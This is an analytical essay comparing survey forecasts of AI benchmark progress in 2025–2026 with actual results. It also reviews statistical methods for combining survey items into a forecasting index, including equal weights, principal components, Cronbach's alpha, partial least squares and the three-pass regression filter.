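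The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Forecasts in an earlier contest showed a similar split within AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concludes that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Its author warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. If the pattern holds, an index that averages forecasts of benchmark scores and computing power would combine errors in opposite directions.

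In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 84th percentile. The choice of group mattered far less, since the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. However, a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

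Even so, the median forecast did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. Individual forecasters beat neither. The institute attributes these results to the fact that many of the 38 resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks, where a forecast of no change would have been far too low. The gain of one standard deviation was also measured across all subjects together, and the median forecasts for AI were still too low.

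### Five benchmarks in 2025

The best result for direct questions comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025. Epoch AI counts 421 respondents, while AI Futures Project ranked 413. Between 345 and 380 respondents answered each benchmark question. Three benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast minus result |
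|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the result was listed as 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

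On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have been off by 30. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Their 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Between 127 and 149 people gave a valid interval for each benchmark.

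Some of the results are less solid than they look in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would mean the forecast was too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores are not quite comparable. For FrontierMath, respondents saw OpenAI's own measurement of o3, which was 24%, but Epoch's measurements determined the result. Epoch's highest figure for o3 was 18.7%, so the year's gain was 22 points on its measurements instead of 17.

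The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already passed the median of the early answers before 2025 began. The later answers were about 10 points too high, and the median of the two groups combined was almost exactly right.

Some respondents explained their forecasts, which gives Epoch an idea of what went wrong on other questions. On Cybench, many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at computer attacks would attract scrutiny. They misjudged what companies would report as well as what the models could do, a risk with every direct question about a published score. Other Cybench respondents simply did not extrapolate the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies worked hard to improve this score and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of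 the range. Epoch finds both arguments reasonable and is somewhat puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It does not think forecasters should learn much from that miss.

Forecasts about the consequences of AI had a more mixed record. The median respondent put the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

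Most respondents to AI Digest's survey came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, 12 years before the 50% date in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. The sample therefore already leaned towards expecting fast progress, and AI did progress fast in 2025. A year in which AI stalled would have tested whether these respondents forecast well or are just optimistic about AI.

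### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The LEAP panel is larger in scope and more varied, and its benchmark forecasts have been less accurate. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

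The benchmark is small enough to exaggerate the error. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had 15 problems, that each of the four leading models had solved one at the time of the survey, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem therefore counts for 6.7 percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. The leading models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. This makes the jump look less dramatic, but the forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score by a single model.

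Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The two figures conflict, but both are far above the forecast. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

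On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, again more than most of the panel. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd joined LEAP, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was nearly right.

LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 are more recent and look more accurate, with group medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos before the survey closed, so the public's forecast of 3 hours was already too low. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will also be too low if any model in the rest of the year exceeds Claude Mythos's value by more than about 10%. Todd forecast 6 hours, which he considers on track.

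AI Digest's survey for 2026 cannot yet add to this record, because AI Futures Project does not appear to have scored any of the answers.

### Todd's comparison of forecaster groups

Todd compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what those leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

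He starts with his own predictions. Some come from a March 2025 article describing what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. These were not formal forecasts, and he judges about three of them on track and three or four too slow. The others are his answers as a LEAP panelist, which he compares with the medians of the panel's groups. Three of the results fell inside his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were much too low. Because this part of the comparison covers only questions that he had answered and chose to revisit, it is not a random sample of AI forecasts and does not show how often the groups would rank in the same order on other questions. On the time horizon, for example, superforecasters gave a slightly higher median than experts did.

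Scoring forecasts before their target date also makes underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by October, because the best score so far can't fall, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's comments on LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. Timing can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make smaller errors look more one-sided than they are.

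Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He also treated low benchmark scores as if they rose by the same number of percentage points in each period. At a constant pace, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in a similar time, rather than only to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were better afterwards.

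Some forecasts in his comparison were right. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Panelists generally expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%, a modest error compared with those on mathematics and programming.

### Forecasts of dates

In the AI Impacts surveys, experts also predicted when AI would first manage particular tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey about six years later and judged that, overall, the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". This is the clearest evidence against the idea that AI researchers always underestimate progress. But an overall verdict can hide errors that cancel out, when some tasks arrive early and others late. At the time of the article, AI could write high-school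 essays but could not fold laundry.

The December 2024 wave may contain a much larger error. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody has formally validated the solution, and Todd thinks validation could take several years, so the forecast does not yet count as a miss. Todd's own estimate of the probability of such a result by the end of 2027 was 7%.

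Direct questions about benchmarks have predicted results well over one year in one sample that expected fast progress. Elsewhere, the median forecasts have mostly been too low. An index built from LEAP's answers could therefore beat the panel's median on LiveCodeBench Pro or FrontierMath just by giving higher numbers. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would do the same without extra questions, although it would have made the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse. To show that its extra questions improve its forecasts, an index has to beat the median after such a correction, with the amount based on earlier surveys.

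## Adding items with equal weights, and when one question does better

Adding questions helps to the extent that their errors cancel out. Suppose each standardised item is the sum of a general expectation of fast progress, which all the items share, and an error that is independent of the other items' errors. If any two items correlate at 0.4, the shared part accounts for 40% of each item's variance and the error for 60%. In a sum of five items, the variance of the shared part grows with the square of the number of items, to 25 × 0.4 = 10. The errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to the number of items, to 5 × 0.6 = 3. The shared part therefore makes up 10/13, or 77%, of the sum's variance.

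This share is the reliability of the sum. For k items that all correlate at r with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors on questions in the same survey are often correlated. *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs* (Bergkvist and Rossiter, 2007) describes a calculation by Drolet and Morrison for errors that correlate at 0.6. At that correlation, two questions provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and no number of questions provides more than 1.67 independent ones would. If an AI survey asks for the years in which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, a person's misunderstanding of HLMI will affect all three answers.

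A reliable index may still predict nothing. Its predictive validity also depends on how strongly the items correlate with the outcome. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), derives the correlation between the outcome and an equal-weight sum of standardised items:

validity = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Here v is the average correlation between an item and the outcome, and r is the average correlation between items. The square root is the standard deviation of the sum. The next table uses invented correlations (0.4 between items and 0.3 between each item and the outcome) because nobody appears to have estimated the real ones for AI surveys.

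| Number of items | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The validity of the sum can never exceed v / √r, which is 0.47 here, however many items are added. Five items achieve about two thirds of the possible gain over a single item, and the next five add only 0.03. Using less similar questions would help more than adding more of the same kind. If the five items correlated at only 0.2 with one another and still at 0.3 with the outcome, the validity of their sum would be 0.50, which is higher than any number of the original items could reach.

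### One strong question among weak ones

An equally weighted index can do worse than its best question when that question is much better than the rest. Suppose the five items again correlate at 0.4 with one another, but one correlates at 0.5 with the outcome and the other four at 0.1. The correlations with the outcome add up to 0.9, and the standard deviation of the sum is √13, or about 3.61. The index therefore has a validity of 0.9 / 3.61 = 0.25, half that of the best question alone.

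Reliability is 0.77 in this example too, so noisy answers don't explain the low validity. The best question predicts well because of something the other four lack, and adding those four weak items dilutes its contribution to the index. The Spearman–Brown formula treats whatever an item doesn't share with the others as error, including the part of the best question that makes it predict well.

For the sum to match the best question here, each of the other four would have to correlate with the outcome at about 0.33, roughly two thirds as strongly as the best one. The sum still beats the average question, which correlates with the outcome at 0.18. By Dawes's formula, this holds whenever the questions correlate positively with the outcome and imperfectly with one another. Adding is therefore better than picking a question at random, but it can be worse than using the best question if the analyst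 knows which one that is.

In an AI survey, the strong item may be a direct question, such as one asking for a forecast of METR's time horizon. The answer can reflect knowledge of METR's tasks and of models that companies are about to release, while an HLMI date mostly reflects a general view of AI. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores in AI Digest's 2025 survey, the gains implied by the median forecasts correlated at about 0.92 with the actual gains, measured from the scores after o3. That is encouraging, but with only four benchmarks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to almost 1.

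### Principal components and Cronbach's alpha

An analyst who doesn't want to choose weights by hand might use the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures most of the items' own variation. To find it, a computer looks for the weights that give the sum the largest variance, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1 so that it can't simply make every weight bigger. If all items correlate equally at r, the variance to maximise is

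variance = (1 − r) + r(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)²

For positive r, this is largest when the sum of the weights is largest. If the sum of their squares is fixed, that happens when all the weights are equal. The first principal component is then the plain sum on a different scale, so in the example with one strong question it also has a validity of 0.25.

The first principal component can do worse than the plain sum if the strong question correlates less with the others. Suppose the strong question correlates at only 0.2 with each weak one, while the weak ones still correlate at 0.4 with one another. The first principal component then gives the strong question about 60% of the weight of each weak one because of its lower correlations. The component's validity is 0.22, compared with 0.27 for the plain sum and 0.50 for the strong question alone. In a survey that is mostly about the distant future, a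 direct question about one benchmark could easily correlate this weakly with the other questions.

Researchers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the items agree with one another. For standardised items, alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with the average correlation between items as r. The formula doesn't include the items' correlations with the outcome, so alpha would be the same even if those were all zero. Alpha is 0.77 both for the five equally good items and for the one strong and four weak items, though the first sum has a validity of 0.42 and the second 0.25. It is only 0.56 for the five items that correlate at 0.2 with one another, though their sum predicts better than either of the others.

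Alpha also rises with the number of items, so forty items that correlate at only 0.1 with one another have an alpha of 0.82. Bergkvist and Rossiter cite Cortina's warning against using alpha before checking that the items measure a single thing. They also describe an experiment in which Drolet and Morrison put an item about familiarity into a set of questions about how much people liked an advertisement. As the set grew from two items to ten, the gap between answers to the first item and to the familiarity item shrank by about 38%. People had started to answer the familiarity item like its neighbours, which raises alpha and makes it harder to notice that the item doesn't belong. The two answer formats in AI Impacts' survey could inflate alpha in a similar way.

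A low alpha is no reason to reject an index that predicts well. Gorsuch and McFarland point out that a very unreliable measure could not correlate strongly with anything, so a measure with high predictive validity must be reliable enough. Bergkvist and Rossiter adopt this argument.

### The argument for equal weights

Equal weights often predict new cases about as well as weights fitted to past outcomes. Dawes compares the two methods, along with human judgement, in several psychology studies. The fitted weights in the table come from regression, and their correlations are for cases not used in the fitting.

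| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predictors in the Oregon study were an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's undergraduate institution. An equal-weight sum of the three predicted professors' later ratings much better than the admissions committee's scores did, although Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

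Fitted weights did better than equal weights only in the study of 861 patients. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better on new data. The patient study had 78 cases per predictor, the Illinois study had nine, and the Oregon study, where Dawes fitted the weights on half the students, had about 18. By that rule, an index with five survey items would need 75 to 100 past outcomes, but AI Impacts has run only four waves of its survey.

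Equal weights do well partly because predictions change little when the weights change. If two standardised items X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If the items correlate at 0.4, the sums correlate at 0.91. Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only their signs. On average, these predicted about as well as models fitted to the judges' decisions.

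Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, makes the argument mathematically. For a single standardised predictor, using the wrong coefficient increases the unexplained share of the outcome's variance by the square of the error. If the best coefficient is 0.9, any value between 0.8 and 1.0 adds at most 1 percentage point. Wainer extends this to several predictors whose best coefficients all fall within a range 0.5 wide, such as 0.25 to 0.75, and concludes that setting them all to the middle value loses little accuracy. The largest possible error is then 0.25, which adds about 6 percentage points for one predictor, so the loss can add up when several uncorrelated predictors have coefficients near the ends of the range.

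Equal weights also have an advantage on new data, because they can't fit the noise in a sample and a few extreme cases can't distort them. Wainer therefore recommends them for nearly all prediction, even with large samples. Einhorn and Hogarth don't recommend them when a large sample shows that the best weights are unequal. The patient study supports Einhorn and Hogarth, since fitted weights did clearly better in it.

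Wainer's theorem doesn't cover the example with one strong question, because the best coefficients are about 0.60 for the strong question and −0.06 for each weak one, which don't fit in a band 0.5 wide. Wainer also advises dropping predictors that have small coefficients and correlate weakly with the outcome, which would leave only the strong question. But an analyst can't calculate those coefficients without a record of outcomes. For AI surveys, equal weights remove the need to estimate weights from four waves, but the analyst still has to choose the items by judgement.

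Dawes thinks experts usually know which predictors matter and in which direction, but combine them badly. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. This is an argument for asking AI researchers about several specific developments and adding up the answers, instead of relying on one broad question such as the date of HLMI.

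In other cases, a single measure has beaten the combinations. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Linear models were right for about 78%, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80%. The margin is small, and a ratio picked after seeing the results will usually look better than one chosen beforehand.

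### Single questions and scales in marketing research

Marketing researchers have compared single questions with multi-item scales directly. Bergkvist and Rossiter showed 92 business students real advertisements for a painkiller, a coffee, a pension plan and a brand of jeans, all new to the local market. The students rated each advertisement on three scales (good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, favourable or unfavourable) and then rated the brand. The researchers excluded students for whom a product was irrelevant, which left between 55 and 86 students per advertisement.

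The three ratings together correlated with liking the brand at 0.68 to 0.77, and the "good or bad" rating alone at 0.66 to 0.75. None of the differences was statistically significant, so Bergkvist and Rossiter recommend single questions for anything that respondents picture easily and in much the same way, but not for abstract subjects. By that standard, one question might be enough for next year's best score on a named benchmark, but not for a general expectation of fast progress.

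*Measure Twice and Cut Once* objects that both sets of ratings came from the same survey at the same time. The study it criticizes shows that one answer can stand in for three when people rate an advertisement and a brand in one sitting, but it doesn't show whether that answer predicts later outcomes. Song, Howe and colleagues, in *Examining the Concurrent and Predictive Validity of Single Items*, come closer to a real forecast because they used repeated measurements from people's daily lives. Single items had significant predictive validity in 27 of 29 models. A single question can evidently predict later measurements, though a significant result doesn't show that it is as good as a scale.

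In *Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement*, Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues (2012) criticise Bergkvist and Rossiter for using a statistical test meant for separate groups of people when the same students had supplied both measures. When Diamantopoulos and colleagues repeated the study with 520 students and a more suitable test, the full scale predicted brand attitude significantly better than any single item for three of the four advertisements. For the fourth, which was for a painkiller, one item did about as well as the full scale.

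They then asked 50 consumers to rate four car brands. For one brand, an item on how delightful the car was had a correlation of 0.62 with liking the brand, compared with 0.53 for the full scale. For another brand, the item's correlation was only 0.42, while the scale's was again 0.53. A researcher who had chosen the item because it beat the scale for the first brand would have predicted liking for the second less accurately than with the scale.

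Diamantopoulos and colleagues simulated 181,758 datasets to find out when a single item does better than the full scale. They varied the number of items, the number of respondents, and the correlations among the items and with the outcome. The full scale was significantly better in 59.9% of the runs and the single item in 14.1%. These overall shares depend on the mix of conditions they simulated, so the breakdown by the quality of the single item is more useful.

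| Single item's correlation with the outcome, relative to the other items | Single item better | No significant difference | Full scale better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 higher | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.10 higher | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| The same | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| 0.10 lower | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.20 lower | 1% | 6% | 93% |

A single item needs a substantial advantage to beat the scale often, and a wrong choice usually reduces accuracy. The researchers suggest considering single items for samples under 50, where the simulation produced more ties. With so few cases, though, a tie may only mean that the test couldn't detect a real difference, and a test on four survey waves would be even less able to detect one.

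The items in these marketing scales are close to synonyms, so the researchers had little reason to expect any one of them to predict best. But a direct question about a benchmark concerns the outcome itself, so an analyst has a reason to favour it before seeing any results.

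## Weighting the items by partial least squares

Partial least squares uses past outcomes to set the weight of each question. An analyst may suspect that a direct question about a benchmark deserves more weight than one about the date of HLMI, but not know how much more. The method calculates the weights from a table of past cases, such as survey waves, that lists the answers and the later outcome for each case.

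### The algorithm

The procedure has several versions. Del Val, Berrendero and Suárez describe the oldest version for a single outcome in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023). For k items z₁ to zₖ and an outcome y, it works as follows.

1. Standardise the items and the outcome.
2. Calculate the covariance cⱼ of each item with the outcome, and make the weights proportional to these covariances: wⱼ = cⱼ / √(c₁² + … + cₖ²).
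3. Add up the weighted items to get a score for each case: t = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ.
4. Regress the outcome on the score. The slope is q = cov(t, y) / var(t), and the forecast so far is qt.
5. Remove from each item the part that the score explains, which leaves zⱼ − pⱼt, where pⱼ = cov(zⱼ, t) / var(t).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with what remains of the items.

Each round produces one score, or component, that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The forecast is a weighted sum of the components, q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …. With one component, the result is an ordinary composite index whose weights are the items' correlations with past outcomes.

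Analysts usually choose the number of components by cross-validation. They set some cases aside, run the whole procedure on the rest, and forecast the ones they set aside. After repeating this with different cases and different numbers of components, they keep the number that gave the smallest errors. If the cases are in time order, analysts should fit the weights only to cases that came before the one being forecast.

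One component is sometimes enough. Assunção and Fernandes (2024), in *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares*, forecast Portugal's quarterly GDP growth from indicators such as industrial production, cement sales and card transactions. They fitted each model to 59 quarters, forecast the next quarter, then moved the window forward by one quarter, which gave 36 forecasts for 2015 to 2023. The average error was 0.57 percentage points with one component, 0.58 with two and 0.59 with three, compared with 0.60 for ordinary regression. These differences are small, and most of the advantage came after 2019. Assunção and Fernandes had chosen indicators that they expected to be relevant to GDP, so a single score could summarise them well. Survey questions about AI may vary much more in quality.

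### Principal components, ordinary regression and the five-item example

A formula that del Val and colleagues give for the squared covariance between a score and the outcome shows how PLS differs from its two main alternatives:

cov(t, y)² = var(t) × corr(t, y)² × var(y)

The weights do not affect the outcome's variance, var(y). The first principal component maximises the score's variance, var(t), without using the outcome. Ordinary regression maximises the score's squared correlation with the outcome, regardless of the score's variance. The first PLS component maximises the product of var(t) and this squared correlation.

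In the earlier example, one strong item correlated at 0.5 with the outcome, four weak items each correlated at 0.1 with it, and any two items correlated at 0.4 with each other. PLS gives the strong item five times the weight of each weak one. The table below compares four ways of weighting these items, each with squared weights that add up to 1.

| Weighting | Variance of the score | Correlation with the outcome | Variance × squared correlation |
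|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component (equal weights here) | 2.60 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| First PLS component | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Strong item alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The first PLS component does much better than equal weights but worse than the strong item alone. Each weak item gets a positive weight because it correlates positively with the outcome. But that correlation comes entirely from what the weak items share with the strong one, so adding them to the strong item makes the forecast worse. The first component can't correct for this because PLS bases each item's weight only on that item's own correlation with the outcome.

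After the first score is removed from the items, their remainders have covariances with the outcome of 0.12 for the strong item and −0.14 for each weak item. The second component therefore corrects the mistake by subtracting the weak items. Together, the two components correlate with the outcome at 0.52 and give the same coefficients as ordinary regression, 0.60 for the strong item and −0.06 for each weak one.

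Del Val and colleagues prove that the number of components PLS needs to match ordinary regression is at most the number of different variances among the items' principal components. When five items all correlate at 0.4, one principal component has a variance of 2.6 and the other four have a variance of 0.6, so two PLS components are enough. In a real sample, the four smaller variances would differ slightly by chance, so two PLS components would only come close to ordinary regression, and five would match it exactly.

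Weighting the items by PLS improves the correlation by only about 0.02 over the strong item alone. PLS is more useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance which item is strong, or when several items each contain some separate information about the outcome.

Which method needs fewer components depends on how the items correlate. In simulations with 30 predictors and 1,000 cases, del Val and colleagues found that one PLS component predicted very accurately when all the principal components had similar variances, while regression on principal components improved only gradually as they added more. They conclude that principal components work best when a few of them account for most of the variation. This may be true of AI surveys if most answers reflect a general expectation of fast progress. But a principal component helps only if it is related to the outcome, and the benchmark question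 in the example adds information that the largest component mostly does not capture.

### The cost of estimating the weights

The correlations of 0.41 and 0.52 assume that the analyst knows every true correlation, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from past cases. If a true correlation is small and the cases are independent, the standard error of its estimate (the typical error due to chance) is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of cases.

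| Cases | Standard error of a small correlation |
|---|---|
| 421 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.58 |

AI Digest's 2025 survey had 421 respondents by Epoch's count, but they are not separate cases for forecasting AI progress. Five benchmarks over two years would provide ten cases, which would not be fully independent. An analyst could easily distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.1 with 421 cases, but not with ten.

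Even ten independent cases would leave the weights largely to chance. An item with a true correlation of 0.1 would get a negative weight almost 40% of the time, and answers that pointed to faster progress would then lower the forecast. In about a third of samples, at least one of the four weak items would appear more predictive than the strong one. By a rough calculation, one PLS component fitted to ten cases would correlate with new outcomes at about 0.25 on average, no better than equal weights. With 421 cases the figure would be about 0.40, close to the 0.41 expected if the true correlations were known.

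Ordinary regression is even riskier with so few cases. If it used all five items, its squared errors on new cases would be, on average, about twice as large as those from always forecasting the mean outcome. PLS with one component avoids much of this risk because it doesn't estimate how each item relates to the outcome with the other items held constant.

PLS can still fit noise. If none of the five items were truly related to the outcome, an index with weights fixed in advance would still appear to explain about 11% of the variation among ten cases, and ordinary regression about 56%. One PLS component would fall between the two, although the analyst estimates only one slope in the last step. As *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010) explains, the components depend on the outcome, so they are already fitted to the sample before the analyst estimates that slope.

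### From Herman Wold to economic forecasting

The statistician Herman Wold published the procedure behind PLS in 1966 for calculating principal components. His son Svante Wold and Harald Martens later modified it to predict an outcome, according to *Jointly Sparse Global SIMPLS Regression* (2014). The method became popular in chemistry, where an instrument may measure a sample's light absorption at hundreds of wavelengths but the researcher has only a few dozen samples. When there are more predictors than cases, ordinary regression has no unique solution, but PLS can still produce a forecast.

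Economists often have the same problem, with hundreds of economic series but few years of data. Their standard solution was to extract principal components from the series and use those to forecast. Kelly and Pruitt (2011), in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, proposed a method that uses the outcome to find the relevant information. It needs a proxy, which is a variable that reflects whatever drives the outcome. In the simplest version the proxy is the outcome itself. The method then has three steps, which this example applies to AI surveys:

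1. For each survey item, regress its values over all waves on the proxy. The slope shows how strongly the item moves with the proxy.
2. For each wave, regress the values of all the items on those slopes. The new slope is the index value for that wave. It is high when the items that move most with the proxy have high values.
3. Regress the later outcome on the index, and use the result to forecast.

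Kelly and Pruitt show that PLS is a special case of the three-pass method. They also prove that the method's forecasts approach the best possible ones even if most of the variation in the predictors is unrelated to the outcome. Principal components are guaranteed to do this only if the forecaster uses enough of them to cover every influence on the predictors. In an AI survey, for example, public excitement about chatbots might affect most answers but be unrelated to how much benchmark scores rise the following year. The first principal component would mostly measure excitement, while the three-pass method would give it little weight.

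The proof applies as both the number of predictors and the number of periods become large. Adding fifty questions to an AI survey next year would not make up for having only four waves.

The choice of proxy could help a little. Kelly and Pruitt point out that a proxy less noisy than the outcome can improve forecasts in small samples. To forecast one erratic benchmark, an analyst could set the weights with the rise in a capability index and use the benchmark only in the last step. The proxy can also come from theory. Kelly and Pruitt used growth in economic activity and in the money supply as proxies to forecast inflation, and their forecasts were more accurate than those from principal components or from proxies chosen automatically by the method.

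The three-pass method also handles missing values easily, because each regression can use whatever data are available. If the cases were individual people, this would be useful for AI Impacts' survey, in which respondents see different questions.

### PLS path modelling

Many questionnaire studies that report using PLS use PLS path modelling, a related method that estimates the relationships among several latent variables, each with its own set of items. For example, a researcher might use it to study whether trust in AI tools leads people to find them useful, and whether finding them useful leads people to use them more. PLS regression, by contrast, forecasts an outcome from one set of items.

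The software starts with a rough score for each latent variable, then reweights the items and recalculates the scores repeatedly until the weights stop changing. In Mode A, items get more weight if they correlate strongly with the scores of connected latent variables. In Mode B, the weights come from regressing those scores on all of the latent variable's items together. With one set of items and a single observed outcome, Mode A gives the first component of PLS regression and Mode B gives ordinary regression.

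Researchers have applied path modelling to survey answers about AI, but not to forecasts of benchmark results. Russo (2024), in *Navigating the Complexity of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, used answers from 183 software engineers and found that their adoption of AI tools depended mainly on whether the tools fitted into their existing way of working. Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, tested five path models on answers from 152 software professionals about AI use and problems in their teams. Both studies relate survey answers to other answers from the same people, so they provide no evidence on whether a survey index can predict the later performance of AI models.

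Path modelling also distinguishes between reflective and formative measurement. In reflective measurement, the latent variable causes the answers. For example, a general expectation of fast progress might lead someone to give an early date for HLMI and a high forecast for next year's coding scores. The items should then correlate, and dropping one makes the index less reliable but doesn't change what it measures. In formative measurement, the items together make up what the researcher wants to measure. An index of expected investment in AI could combine forecasts of spending on chips, data centres and researchers' salaries. Those forecasts need not correlate, and leaving out chips would change what the index measures.

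The distinction affects which items an analyst chooses. In a reflective index, a question that correlates weakly with the others looks like a poor measure. In a formative index, it may be the most valuable one, because no other question covers its subject. An analyst who wants only to predict an outcome can include both kinds of item and judge the index by how accurate its forecasts are.

### The dispute over path modelling

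Rönkkö and Evermann (2013), in *A Critical Examination of Common Beliefs About Partial Least Squares Path Modeling*, reviewed how leading management journals had used partial least squares (PLS) path modelling and argued that many users misunderstood what it could do. Their summary, *Not a Silver Bullet* (2013), rejects six common beliefs, including that PLS reduces the effect of measurement error, that it can confirm whether items measure what a researcher intends, and that it works with very small samples. They trace many of these beliefs to a few marketing articles that gave little evidence for them.

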